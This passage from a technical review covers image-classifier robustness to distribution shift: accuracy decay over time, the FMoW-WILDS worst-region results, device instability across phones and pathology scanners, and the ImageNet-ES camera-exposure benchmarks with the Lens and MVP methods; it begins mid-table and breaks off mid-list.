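|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite pictures | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a research preprint, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

Models decayed least on the satellite task, but its test pictures were from 2016 and 2017, right after the training years of 2002 to 2015. The portraits cover a much longer period, with training pictures from 1930 to 1969 and test pictures from 1970 to 2013. Yao and colleagues included only datasets where performance dropped substantially, so the table can't show how often models keep their accuracy.

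Decay also need not be steady. Models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the former were further from the training years. Perhaps some hairstyles of the early 1980s were especially misleading. Sensor noise is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because the portraits are greyscale and only 32 pixels wide, which removes most fine detail. The size of the drop is uncertain, because later accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across three training runs.

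Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods, including several meant to ignore differences between periods. None was consistently better than ordinary training.

### FMoW-WILDS: one region behind the average

The satellite pictures come from FMoW-WILDS, one of the ten datasets that Koh and colleagues assembled. A network has to classify each picture as one of 62 types of land or building use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. In the original version, the training pictures are from 2002 to 2013. The reference test set has 11,327 other pictures from those years, and the later test set has 22,108 from 2016 to 2018, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Each building's pictures appear in only one of the sets, so the network can't do well by memorising a place.

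Koh and colleagues measure the network's accuracy separately for Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, then report the lowest of the five. It was 57.4% for the earlier years and 32.8% for the later ones. The lowest region may differ between the two periods, but every region scored at least 57.4% in the earlier years, so the region that scored lowest in the later years lost at least 24.6 points.

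Most of this is not visible in average accuracy, which fell by only 4.0 points in Yao and colleagues' version. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because that version uses training pictures up to 2015, but both can be true. If a region supplies 10% of the test pictures and loses 25 points, while the others lose 2, the average falls by 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.3 points.

Accuracy is generally lowest for Africa, which has the second-fewest training pictures. Scarcity alone is a poor explanation, because Oceania has even fewer and usually does better. Location alone doesn't explain the low accuracy either, since accuracy on African pictures from the earlier years was 57.4%. The cause seems to be an interaction between region and year. Later African pictures may show different kinds of buildings, contain a different mix of classes or come from newer satellites. Africa may also have so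 few earlier test pictures that its score for those years is imprecise.

Recent work still treats the problem as open:

- *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the highest worst-group accuracy on later pictures among the methods it compares, with no loss on pictures like the training ones.
- Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, train a separate classifier for each source group and give more weight to those whose pictures resemble the new ones. They report gains in overall and group-averaged accuracy, neither of which guarantees a gain in the worst region.
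- *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) looks for weak subgroups in the earlier pictures, so that a user has some warning before later ones arrive.

Even five regions may be too few. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the pictures by country because places within a continent differ so much. It also keeps only pictures from 2016 and 2017, to reduce the effect of time while studying geography.

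### Photographing an unchanged street again

None of these datasets shows how much a model's output would change if only the photograph's date changed. Tan's study of street photographs comes closer, but it measures perception scores rather than errors.

Tan started with CityPulse, a collection of Street View pictures taken at 757 positions in five US cities between 2007 and 2023. Annotators had marked where a street was substantially redeveloped. Only 51.2% of the panoramas were still available in August 2026, which left 435 unchanged positions and 193 redeveloped ones for the analysis. Tan requested every picture with the same direction, field of view and size, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each one on the twelve qualities.

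Even so, the scores for unchanged streets varied from one visit to the next. At one position in Oakland, for example, nobody built or removed anything between June 2021 and January 2023, but the trees lost their leaves and the second day was overcast. The two scores differed by 1.08 points out of 10, nearly as much as those of two different places.

Three experiments then looked for the source of such differences.

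In the first, Tan had the model score each of 400 pictures from the street panel with the questions in several orders. Averaging over four orders reduced the difference between visits from 0.84 to 0.67 points, and Tan estimates that more orders would reduce it to about 0.6. About half of the variance therefore came from the scoring and half from the two photographs. Identical requests to the model service two months after the first round returned scores that differed by 0.58 points on average, and scores for six of the twelve qualities shifted in a consistent direction. A researcher who scored each year's pictures as they arrived could mistake such a shift for a change in the streets.

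The second was the test with synthetic disturbances, which kept the scene fixed. Realistic disturbances had effects smaller than the scoring noise, but they nearly always made the street look worse. Averaging many pictures reduces random noise but doesn't remove a consistent effect, so if cameras improve over the years, the streets will seem to improve too.

The unchanged streets show such a trend, with later pictures scoring better by 0.028 points for each year between visits. When Tan accounted for changes in sharpness, brightness and four other image statistics, the trend fell to 0.018 points, so about a third of it was associated with measurable image quality. The rest may reflect small real improvements, such as fresh paint, or aspects of image quality that the six statistics don't measure. Over a decade, the unadjusted trend would reach 0.28 points, about as much as the effect of actual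 redevelopment (0.2 to 0.3 points).

The third experiment kept the panorama fixed and changed the virtual camera. The choice of cameras reflects the volunteers' equipment, which included a 2015 dashcam that covers 61° from side to side and a 2024 action camera that covers 96°. Different cameras led to the false reports of physical change described earlier, and the scores followed the same pattern. They differed by 0.53 points between the two cameras and by 0.34 points after Tan matched the framing, compared with 0.31 points for a picture and its recompressed copy. A researcher comparing the 2015 pictures with the 2024 ones could therefore mistake a change of lens for a change in the street.

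Redevelopment did have a detectable effect on groups of streets, which looked wealthier and better maintained but less green. But at a single position, the change in scores was larger for a redeveloped street than for an unchanged one only about 60% of the time. Tan's remedy is to compare redeveloped streets with unchanged ones that the camera cars photographed in the same months, so that shared changes in season and equipment cancel out.

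### When the cameras change with the years

Classifier benchmarks could use a similar remedy, with animals in place of the unchanged streets. If accuracy falls by 8 points for laptops and by 2 for lions, the extra 6 points probably come from changes in laptops and in how people photograph them. This assumes that new cameras affect both classes equally, which may be false, since blur can hide a keyboard more easily than a mane.

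A more direct method uses the camera model recorded with each picture. Let s_c(t) be the share of pictures from camera c in year t, and e_c(t) the classifier's error on them. The change in total error from year t₀ to year t₁ is

Σ s_c(t₀)[e_c(t₁) − e_c(t₀)] + Σ [s_c(t₁) − s_c(t₀)]e_c(t₁).

The first sum is the change in error with the camera held fixed, and the second is the effect of the changed mix of cameras. In an invented example, a compact camera takes 80% of the pictures in 2010 and a phone takes 20%, and by 2020 the shares have swapped. The error rises from 10% to 12% on the compact camera's pictures and from 16% to 18% on the phone's. Total error rises by 5.6 points, from 11.2% to 16.8%, but only 2.0 of those points remain when the camera is held fixed.

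This works only if each camera took pictures in both years. The groups have to be exact camera models, because a 2020 phone has little in common with a 2010 one. People who still use a ten-year-old camera may also photograph different things, and that difference would affect the first sum. YFCC100M records camera details, so someone could try the calculation on CLEAR's pictures. StoreFronts held the camera system fixed by design, and its gaps for 2017 and 2018 were too small to distinguish from zero, but they covered only one or two years.

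If the old cameras disappeared before the new ones arrived, no calculation on the existing pictures can separate the effect of capture year from the effect of the camera. The accuracy gap between years is still a fair measure of how much accuracy an old classifier loses on new photographs, and a reason to retrain it, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier would have lost if everyone had kept their old cameras.

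## The same scene captured by different devices

If the old camera still works, a researcher can photograph the same thing with both cameras and compare the results. Researchers have done this with phones pointed at a screen, phones attached to a microscope, and scanners that digitise tissue slides. The method is easiest to understand from the phone experiments, but most results for current models come from the scanners.

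### What still differs between two pictures

Paired capture records the same subject with each device, so differences in class mix or subject difficulty cannot cause a gap between devices. The pictures may still differ in framing, timing and sensor noise.

Two cameras can't occupy the same spot at once, and their lenses cover different angles. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) uses photos of the same 100 scenes taken by 18 phones on a tripod, and warns that the photos may not line up perfectly. The light also changes slightly between shots when the phones are used one after another.

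Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024), in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, avoided the timing problem by fixing phones to the eyepieces of a microscope with several viewing heads. A Bluetooth switch triggered the phones, so they photographed the same tissue at the same moment. However, the two iPhones used automatic exposure, the four Android phones used a fixed exposure, and the phones saved images in three file formats. Comparing an iPhone with an Android phone in this collection therefore also means comparing two camera apps.

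Sensor noise remains even if nothing moves, because a sensor never records the same scene in exactly the same way twice.

### Five phones in a dark room

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison of phones. The researchers fixed five phones to a single mount facing a computer screen and darkened the room with curtains. The phones were a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and one model each from LG, HTC and Motorola. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. An app on each phone signalled the screen to display a picture and then photographed it. The researchers repeated this process from five angles.

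They report 68,125 photographs in total, but the design they describe would give only 1,537 × 5 × 5 = 38,425, and they don't explain the difference.

A single network, MobileNetV2, classified all the photographs. It is a small network from 2018 for devices with limited computing power. It had been trained on ImageNet's classes, and its weights stayed fixed. The researchers checked its answers by hand and accepted overlapping labels, such as "red wine" for a bottle of red wine.

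The network's accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but it often classified different scenes correctly on different phones. Cidon and colleagues measured this with instability, the share of scenes that a model classifies correctly from at least one device and wrongly from at least one other. Instability was 14–17%. It can be high even when accuracy is equal. For example, if the network fails on 7 scenes in 100 with one phone and on a different 7 with another, its accuracy is 93% on both phones, but the instability is 14%.

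The instability measure excludes scenes that the network got wrong on every phone, even if it gave a different wrong label each time. Cidon and colleagues excluded them because it is hard to say which of two wrong labels is worse. Accuracy was around 60%, so this leaves out many scenes.

The network's confidence was usually low on the unstable scenes, and almost the same whether its answer was right or wrong. For a smaller group of these scenes, its confidence was very high on one phone's picture but not on another's. A user could catch many of the low-confidence scenes by rejecting low-confidence answers, but not all of the scenes in the smaller group.

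The phones photographed a flat, glowing screen showing pictures already taken with another camera. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the phones would handle depth, dim light or movement.

### Repeat shots and the number of devices

Cidon and colleagues also took two photographs of a water bottle with the same Galaxy S10, about a second apart and without touching the phone. The network classified the first as "bubble" and the second as "water bottle". Some of the instability between phones would therefore occur even if all five were the same model.

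Instability also grows with the number of devices. Suppose the network classifies each shot correctly with probability p, independently of the other shots, and all the devices are identical. With k devices, a scene is stable only if all k shots are right or all k are wrong, so the instability is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.95, this is 9.5% for two devices and 22.6% for five, although the devices don't differ at all.

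Real shots of the same scene aren't independent. If they were, a network with 60% accuracy would be right on some phones and wrong on others for 91% of scenes photographed with five phones, far above the observed 14–17%. Whether the network is right therefore depends mostly on the scene. In a more realistic invented example, again with identical devices, 90% of scenes always give the same result, and on the other 10% each shot has a 50% chance of being right. Two shots then disagree on 5% of all scenes, and a set of five contains a disagreement on 9.4%.

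A fair test needs repeat shots from each phone. Let p₁ and p₂ be the network's chances of being right about a certain scene with phones 1 and 2. One shot from each phone gives conflicting results with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two shots from the same phone conflict with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂). If the average of these last two is subtracted from the first, the remainder is

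(p₁ − p₂)².

The remainder is zero if both phones give the same chance of a correct answer. Averaged over scenes, it measures how much the phones differ after random noise is removed, and it doesn't grow with the number of phones. It would still include any difference in framing.

Cidon and colleagues also compared pictures taken with the same phone and found much less instability than between phones. They describe these as repeat photographs of the same object in the figure caption, but as photographs from different angles in the text. If they used all five angles, they had as many pictures per scene as in the comparison between phones, and the lower instability is good evidence that the phones really differ. If they used fewer, part of the difference in instability comes from having fewer pictures.

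### Compression, image processing and the processor

To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues varied one step of the capture pipeline at a time. They used raw files from the iPhone and the Samsung, which contain the sensor's data before most of the phone's processing. To test compression, they converted the files with a single program, ImageMagick, and compressed the results in different ways. To imitate two image signal processors (ISPs), they converted the files once with ImageMagick and once with Adobe Photoshop. The versions compared in these tests come from the same exposure, so framing, timing and sensor noise are identical and no repeat shots are needed.

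To test the effect of the processor and operating system, they loaded the same stored pictures on five phones from Samsung, Huawei, Google, Sony and Xiaomi. The instability was 0.64%, and it came from JPEG decoding, which gave slightly different pixels on the Huawei and Xiaomi phones than on the other three. With PNG files, which every phone decoded identically, there was no instability. They found no evidence that the processor mattered, and the operating system seemed to matter only through its JPEG decoder.

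The tests compare different numbers of versions, so their instabilities aren't directly comparable. The last column of the table corrects for this by estimating how often two versions disagree on average. With three versions, for example, the versions split two against one on every unstable picture, so two of the three pairs disagree and the average is two thirds of the instability. With four or five versions, the split can vary, so the estimate is a range.

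| What varied | Versions | Accuracy (%) | Instability (%) | Average disagreement of a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 5 | 59–64 | 14–17 | 5.6–10.2 |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 54.0–54.5 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9–55.2 | 9.66 | 4.8–6.4 |
| Software ISP | 2 | 54.75 and 49.96 | 14.11 | 14.1 |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | not reported | 0.64 | 0.4 |

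Stronger JPEG compression did not lower accuracy. At quality 50, the files were less than a tenth the size of those at quality 100, and accuracy was half a percentage point higher, though the errors occurred on different pictures.

Accuracy differed more between the two software ISPs than between any of the compression settings. The two ISPs led to different results on 14.11% of pictures and accuracies 4.79 points apart, so the network must have been right only with ImageMagick on 9.45% and only with Photoshop on 4.66%. That difference would be significant under McNemar's test with about 240 or more independent pictures.

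Cidon and colleagues conclude that compression and ISPs explain most of the instability between phones, but their results give some reason to doubt this. Instability is higher between ImageMagick and Photoshop than between an average pair of phones, so the two programs probably differ more than two phone ISPs do. The separate effects also add up to about 31%, roughly twice the total instability between phones.

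Another of their experiments tests the claim more directly. They took raw files from both phones and converted them in the same way, which should have removed most of the instability if compression and ISPs were the main cause. It reduced the instability by only 11.5% on average. Cidon and colleagues point out that the phones may already have processed the "raw" files to some extent, but the lenses, sensors, phone positions and random noise could also account for much of what remained. The experiments show that compression and ISPs can change a classifier's answers, but not how much of the difference between these five phones is due to them.

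### Training a network to ignore the phone

Cidon and colleagues then tried to reduce the instability by stability training. For each training picture x, the network also receives a changed version x′, and it minimises

L = L₀(x) + α·Lₛ(x, x′).

L₀ is the ordinary classification loss. Lₛ penalises the network for treating the two versions differently, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Lₛ compares either the network's predictions or the features just before its last layer. x′ was the Samsung picture with random noise, the same picture with distorted colours and compression, the matching iPhone photograph, or one of only ten iPhone photographs per class.

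The lowest instability between the Samsung and the iPhone was 3.91%, achieved with the matching iPhone photographs and the penalty on features. Using ten iPhone photographs per class gave 4.22%. Distortion, which requires no photographs from the second phone, gave 4.52% with the penalty on predictions.

They say that this kind of training reduced instability by up to about 75%. That fits a drop from the original 14–17% to 3.91%, but the 14–17% is for five phones and the 3.91% is for two. Fine-tuning on Samsung pictures without a stability penalty gave 7.22%, so adding the penalty and the iPhone pictures reduced instability by about 46% from that level.

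Even that estimate is rough. All the published instabilities in this test are multiples of about 0.3 points, which suggests a test set of around 330 scenes. If so, the best method left 13 scenes unstable, compared with 24 for plain fine-tuning, and the difference between 3.91% and 4.22% is a single scene.

When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top three, accuracy rose and instability fell, each by about 30%. This looser criterion helps only in applications where a person can choose from a list.

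No one seems to have repeated the five-phone test with a current classifier. The closest recent work, *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), is about using phones to measure how cloudy a water sample is. It lists software updates among the possible causes of differences between phones, so even the same phone may behave differently a year later. It also warns that a correction for a new phone will look better than it is if it uses the known value of the sample on which it is tested.

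### Tissue slides on several scanners

Tissue slides are well suited to paired capture because they hardly change between scans. Each slide holds a thin, stained slice of tissue on glass, which a scanner turns into a very large picture. Scanners, like phones, differ in optics, colour and compression. Software aligns the scans so that the same cells are in the same place in each.

*Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (2023) contains 44 samples of skin cancer from dogs, each scanned on five devices. The researchers trained one network per scanner to outline the tumours and tested each network on images from all five. They scored the outlines using intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the total area they cover. The best network scored 0.86 on images from its own scanner, and scores dropped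 by as much as 0.38 on images from other scanners.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) uses the same kind of samples and design. To keep the labels constant, people outlined the tissue on one scanner's images, and software copied the outlines to the other scanners' images. The researchers left out six specimens because at least one scan of each had severe artefacts. This keeps severe artefacts out of the comparison, but it also hides part of a scanner's effect if that scanner produces more artefacts than the others.

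In *SCORPION* (2025), Ryu, Song and colleagues show that pairing matters because variation between tissues can hide the scanners' effect. They scanned 48 slides on five devices and cut out ten regions from each slide, which gave 480 sets of five matching pictures. When they plotted the colours and network features of all the pictures together, the scanners overlapped so much that they looked nearly interchangeable. When they instead plotted each picture's difference from the matching picture on one reference scanner, the scanners separated clearly in the features, and all but one separated clearly in the colours.

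Ryu and colleagues also trained a network to outline cancer and measured how well its outlines agreed between scanners. They used the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Across the ten pairs of scanners, the average score was 84.9% and the lowest was 75.6%. Unlike instability, the average over pairs doesn't change just because a study has more scanners, though the lowest score will tend to drop.

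They improved both figures by altering the colours and textures of training pictures and penalising the network if its outlines changed. The best version reached 90.3% on average and 85.4% for the worst pair, and it also outlined the tissue slightly more accurately. Making the penalty too strong raised agreement further but lowered accuracy, since a network's outputs can agree perfectly even if it gives the same useless answer every time.

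### Stable rankings, unstable decisions

Pathology models now usually consist of a small classifier on top of an encoder trained on a huge number of slides. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested 14 encoders on slides from 384 breast cancer patients at a Stockholm hospital, scanning every slide on five devices. Two of the devices were the same Hamamatsu model, so comparing their scans was close to comparing repeat scans from one device.

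One of their tests takes a slide's features from one scanner and looks for the most similar slide among all 384 from another. Between the two Hamamatsu units, nearly every encoder found the same slide almost every time. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, CONCHv1.5 found it for 81.8% of slides and Phikon-v2 for only 25.8%. Rescanning alone can't explain differences that large. Virchow even separated the two Hamamatsu units slightly.

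For the medical tasks, such as grading a tumour or predicting its hormone receptors, Thiringer and colleagues trained classifiers on a different collection and tested them on images from each scanner. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a positive case gets a higher score than a negative one, and found it mostly similar across scanners. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a scanner raises every score by 0.1, the AUC stays the same, while a patient whose score goes from 0.45 to 0.55 crosses a threshold of 0.5 and gets a different result. They found systematic shifts of this kind for most pairs of scanners.

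To see how often the decisions themselves changed, they used Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is the average agreement between pairs of scanners and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the encoder and the task. If half of all the predictions were positive, Pₑ would be 0.5, and two scanners would disagree about 30% of patients at κ = 0.4 and 7.5% at κ = 0.85. Kappa is a better basis for comparing studies than instability, because it corrects for chance and doesn't grow with the number of scanners.

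Consistent predictions across devices can mislead when one result is rare. Only 8.8% of the patients were positive for the protein HER2. An ordinary ResNet trained on everyday photographs gave quite consistent predictions on that task, although it was poor at finding the positive cases. Thiringer and colleagues suspect it mostly predicted negative.

Newer and larger encoders were not consistently more stable. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which also learned from text, were among the most stable, but they were not the most accurate.

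Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, had found a similar problem with lung cancer. They used five encoders to predict a mutation from 323 specimens, each scanned on six devices. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the model's raw scores by the size of their mean. The average ranged from 0.32 to 0.45. This ratio is hard to interpret because raw scores can be positive or negative, and it becomes very large when their mean is close to zero. An average may also hide large differences between pairs of scanners. In *UWarp* (2025), some pairs agreed much better than others in results for a single breast cancer model.

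### Fine-tuning the encoders

Paired scans can also be used for training. Carloni and colleagues added a small network after the encoder and trained it to produce similar embeddings for scans of the same specimen and dissimilar embeddings for scans of different specimens from the same scanner. The variation between scanners fell by 8% to 69%, depending on the encoder, and the AUC rose slightly for all five encoders. Training on more scanners improved the results, up to about five scanners, but two similar scanners from the same manufacturer added little.

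A larger test uses PLISM, the collection that includes Ochi and colleagues' microscope pictures. PLISM covers 46 types of human tissue, 13 staining methods, seven scanners and six phones. The scanners all captured the same slice, but each stain needed a separate, neighbouring slice because a slice can't be stained twice. Changing the stain therefore also slightly changes the cells in the picture.

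*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tuned seven encoders on the PLISM scans. Each encoder then had to match a small picture from one scanner to the picture of the same spot among 256 from another, a task where guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the encoders' success rates from 75.2–97.8% to 99.1–99.7%. When the stain changed instead of the scanner, the rates rose from 56.0–83.0% to 88.3–93.1%. This kind of search can be difficult because neighbouring pieces of tissue look almost identical, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) notes. An encoder that responds to the scanner may therefore rank a lookalike above the true match.

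The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the encoders would handle a completely new scanner. The training data had no images from the two test scanners, but it included the same pieces of tissue and images from other scanner models by the same two manufacturers, Hamamatsu and Leica.

The effects on other tasks were mixed. In 38 cancer classification tasks, the average AUC rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038. On another set of tissue images, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The researchers couldn't tell whether the encoders had stopped using clues about where a slide came from or had lost useful information about the tissue. Predicted probabilities also became less reliable for four of the seven encoders.

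Another approach, which takes less computation, leaves the encoder unchanged and corrects its features. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) learn the correction from paired scans and then apply it to a slide scanned on only one device. Across two encoders and the five SCORPION scanners, this reduced the distance between matching features by 16.3% to 38.5%. But a smaller distance isn't always an improvement. In Thiringer and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary ResNet had the smallest distances because it gave nearly every slide similar features. To find out whether either approach helps patients, researchers would have to check how often a slide still gets a different diagnosis when only the scanner changes.

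## One camera with its settings varied

Two phones or scanners can differ in lens, sensor and processing, so even a perfectly paired comparison doesn't show which part changed the classifier's answer. Keeping one camera in place and changing only its settings avoids this problem. In the main experiments of this kind, researchers rephotographed ImageNet pictures from a screen or a print. Another group printed and framed the pictures differently and did not reproduce the most striking result.

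### ISO, shutter speed and aperture

The brightness that a camera records is proportional to

ISO · t / N²,

where t is the time the shutter stays open and N is the f-number, which is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening. A larger f-number means a smaller opening, so going from f/5 to f/16 cuts the light by a factor of (16/5)², or about ten.

Many combinations of settings give the same brightness, so a photographer can trade noise, motion blur and background blur against one another. Doubling the ISO and halving the shutter time, for example, adds noise but reduces motion blur.

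A badly wrong exposure destroys information. Too much light saturates pixels at their maximum value, so bright details all turn the same white, while too little light leaves faint details lost in the noise. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of research on cameras that adjust themselves to a task, points out that moving the camera to a new viewpoint can't correct blur or saturation.

### ImageNet-ES: pictures on a screen

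To measure how these settings affect classifiers, Baek and colleagues built a benchmark called ImageNet-ES, for "environment and sensor". They displayed 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, one at a time on a large screen and photographed each with the ceiling lamps on and off. The screen and camera stood in a blacked-out room, reported as 1.5 by 1.5 by 2 metres.

Half the pictures form a validation set, photographed at 64 manual settings, and the other half form a test set, photographed at 27. The test settings combine three values each of ISO (250, 2,000 and 16,000), shutter speed (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and aperture (f/5, f/9 and f/16). Every picture also has five auto-exposure shots under each light, because auto exposure may select different settings each time. With 1,000 pictures in each set and two lights, the total is 1,000 × 2 × (64 + 5)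 + 1,000 × 2 × (27 + 5) = 202,000 photographs.

The table shows test-set accuracy in percent. The last column is for the one manual setting that gave the highest accuracy, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results.

| Network | Original pictures | Auto exposure | All 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
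| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

ResNet-50 scored 54.1 points lower on the auto-exposure photographs than on the original pictures. At the best manual setting the drop was only 6.2 points, so most of the loss came from the exposure, and photographing a screen does little harm in itself. DINOv2-g, with 1.1 billion parameters, lost 10.4 points under auto exposure and 0.5 at the best setting. A good exposure could also make up for a smaller network. EfficientNet-B0, with 5 million parameters, did better at its best setting than OpenCLIP-h, with 632 million, did under auto exposure.

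The average over all 27 settings is a poor measure of performance in ordinary use. The brightest combination records 64 × 250 × 10.24, or about 160,000, times as much brightness as the darkest, so some photographs are bound to be almost black or almost white. This makes it even more surprising that ResNet-50 did worse under auto exposure than it did on average across the manual settings.

Baek and colleagues' explanation is that auto exposure is designed to please people. They found that some settings with high accuracy produced pale photographs that people could hardly make out. Another possible reason is that the camera measured light over its whole frame, while the classifier received only a crop of the screen. An exposure that brightens a dark room can easily overexpose a bright screen. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

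The lamps mattered less than the camera settings. Under auto exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the network. At the most sensitive manual setting, the difference was as large as 18.2 points. Because the effect of the lamps depends on the exposure, a test at a single setting could find almost any effect between these values.

The screen also limits what the experiment can show. Nothing on it moves, so a slow shutter causes no motion blur, and the screen is flat, so a wide aperture has no background to blur. The settings therefore changed mainly brightness and noise. A slow shutter would probably do more harm in a street or a kitchen, where things move. Baek and colleagues add that a screen gives off its own light, unlike most objects, and suggest using real objects or prints instead.

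### Synthetic corruptions and real exposures

Researchers often test robustness with ImageNet-C, which adds computer-generated noise, blur and other damage to ImageNet pictures. Baek and colleagues checked whether training that helps on ImageNet-C also helps on real exposures. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and measured each version's accuracy in percent on three test sets.

| Fine-tuning | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
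|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, resizing and flips | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops, resizing and flips, with half the pictures from ImageNet-ES | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix, the two strong augmentations that Hendrycks and colleagues had tried on storefronts, raised accuracy on the synthetic corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4%. On the real photographs, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. That 1.3-point loss may be chance, since each method has only one reported result, but the real photographs show no sign of the 5.7-point gain seen on the synthetic corruptions.

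A second comparison suggests the opposite. A published ResNet-50 trained with the same two augmentations scored 61.4% over all manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. According to the paper, the augmented model was also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so either the extra images or the augmentations could explain the 11.2-point difference. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence about the augmentations because it changes fewer things at once.

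Training on ImageNet-ES photographs improved the score by 6.2 points. The training and test photographs showed different pictures at different camera settings, but they shared the same room, screen and camera. The network may therefore have learned to handle bad exposures, or only to handle photographs of that screen.

### Lens: choosing the exposure by confidence

If the best exposure is so much better than the camera's own choice, a system could try several and keep the most useful one. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, proposed a method for this called Lens. The camera photographs a scene s with every candidate setting p, and the classifier M processes all the photographs. Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence:

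p̂ = argmaxₚ maxᶜ P_M(c | x_{s,p}),

where x_{s,p} is the photograph and P_M(c | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class c. The method needs no labels and no further training.

The earlier experiment gave some support for using confidence. In it, Baek and colleagues compared five scores meant to flag pictures on which a classifier is unreliable. The newer scores were good at detecting objects from unknown classes, but one of them failed to flag many badly exposed photographs that the classifier got wrong. Confidence followed accuracy more closely.

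To test Lens on things that don't emit light, Baek, Han and colleagues made a second benchmark, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC and photographed them from 28 centimetres away with the same camera as before, a Canon EOS RP. Two lamps provided six lighting conditions. They photographed each picture under each condition with the same 27 manual settings and five auto-exposure shots, producing 192,000 photographs.

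The table gives average accuracy in percent over 12 networks. They averaged 90.7% on the original pictures.

| Choice of exposure | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Random manual setting | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| One fixed setting, chosen in hindsight | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each picture, chosen in hindsight | 95.4 | 77.3 |

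Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both benchmarks. On the printed pictures, however, it beat a single fixed setting by only 1.5 points, so very little of its advantage over auto exposure there came from adapting to each picture.

The advantage over a fixed setting looks larger on the screen pictures, at 12.2 points, but the same fixed setting was used for both benchmarks, and a glowing screen and a dimly lit print need very different exposures. The 2024 paper chose its best manual setting for the screen pictures alone, and that setting beat Lens on all eleven networks that appear in both papers, by 0.9 to 4.2 points. Finding such a setting requires labelled test photographs, which Lens doesn't need. But if the scene and lighting hardly change, one good fixed setting may work just as well.

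The bottom row of the table overstates how achievable perfect control is. It counts a picture as correct if any of its 27 exposures gives the right label, and some of those successes are luck. A network with an independent 5% chance of being right on each of 27 useless photographs would be right at least once for 75% of pictures. Real exposures of the same picture aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but no method without access to the labels could reach the figure in the bottom row.

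Taking 27 photographs also takes about 2.4 seconds per scene. Baek, Han and colleagues reduced this to 0.16 seconds by using only the 18 settings with the shortest shutter times. ResNet-18's accuracy hardly changed on the screen pictures, going from 73.8% to 73.7%. On the printed ones it fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, still well above the 13.1% for auto exposure. The drop was presumably because the prints were dimmer and needed longer shutter times.

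The method fails when a network is confidently wrong, and the paper lists this as its main limitation.

### Vision-language models: voting over several exposures

In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended exposure control to CLIP, which compares pictures with written class names. They argue that one photograph, even one the model classifies with high confidence, is a poor basis for a decision. When Lens led CLIP to a wrong answer on the printed pictures, the chosen photograph often had features unlike those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, despite CLIP's high confidence.

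Their method, MVP, works in four steps:

1. The camera photographs the scene at all 27 settings.
2. MVP compares the mean and variance of each photograph's features, in the first three layers of the network, with those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It keeps the five closest photographs.
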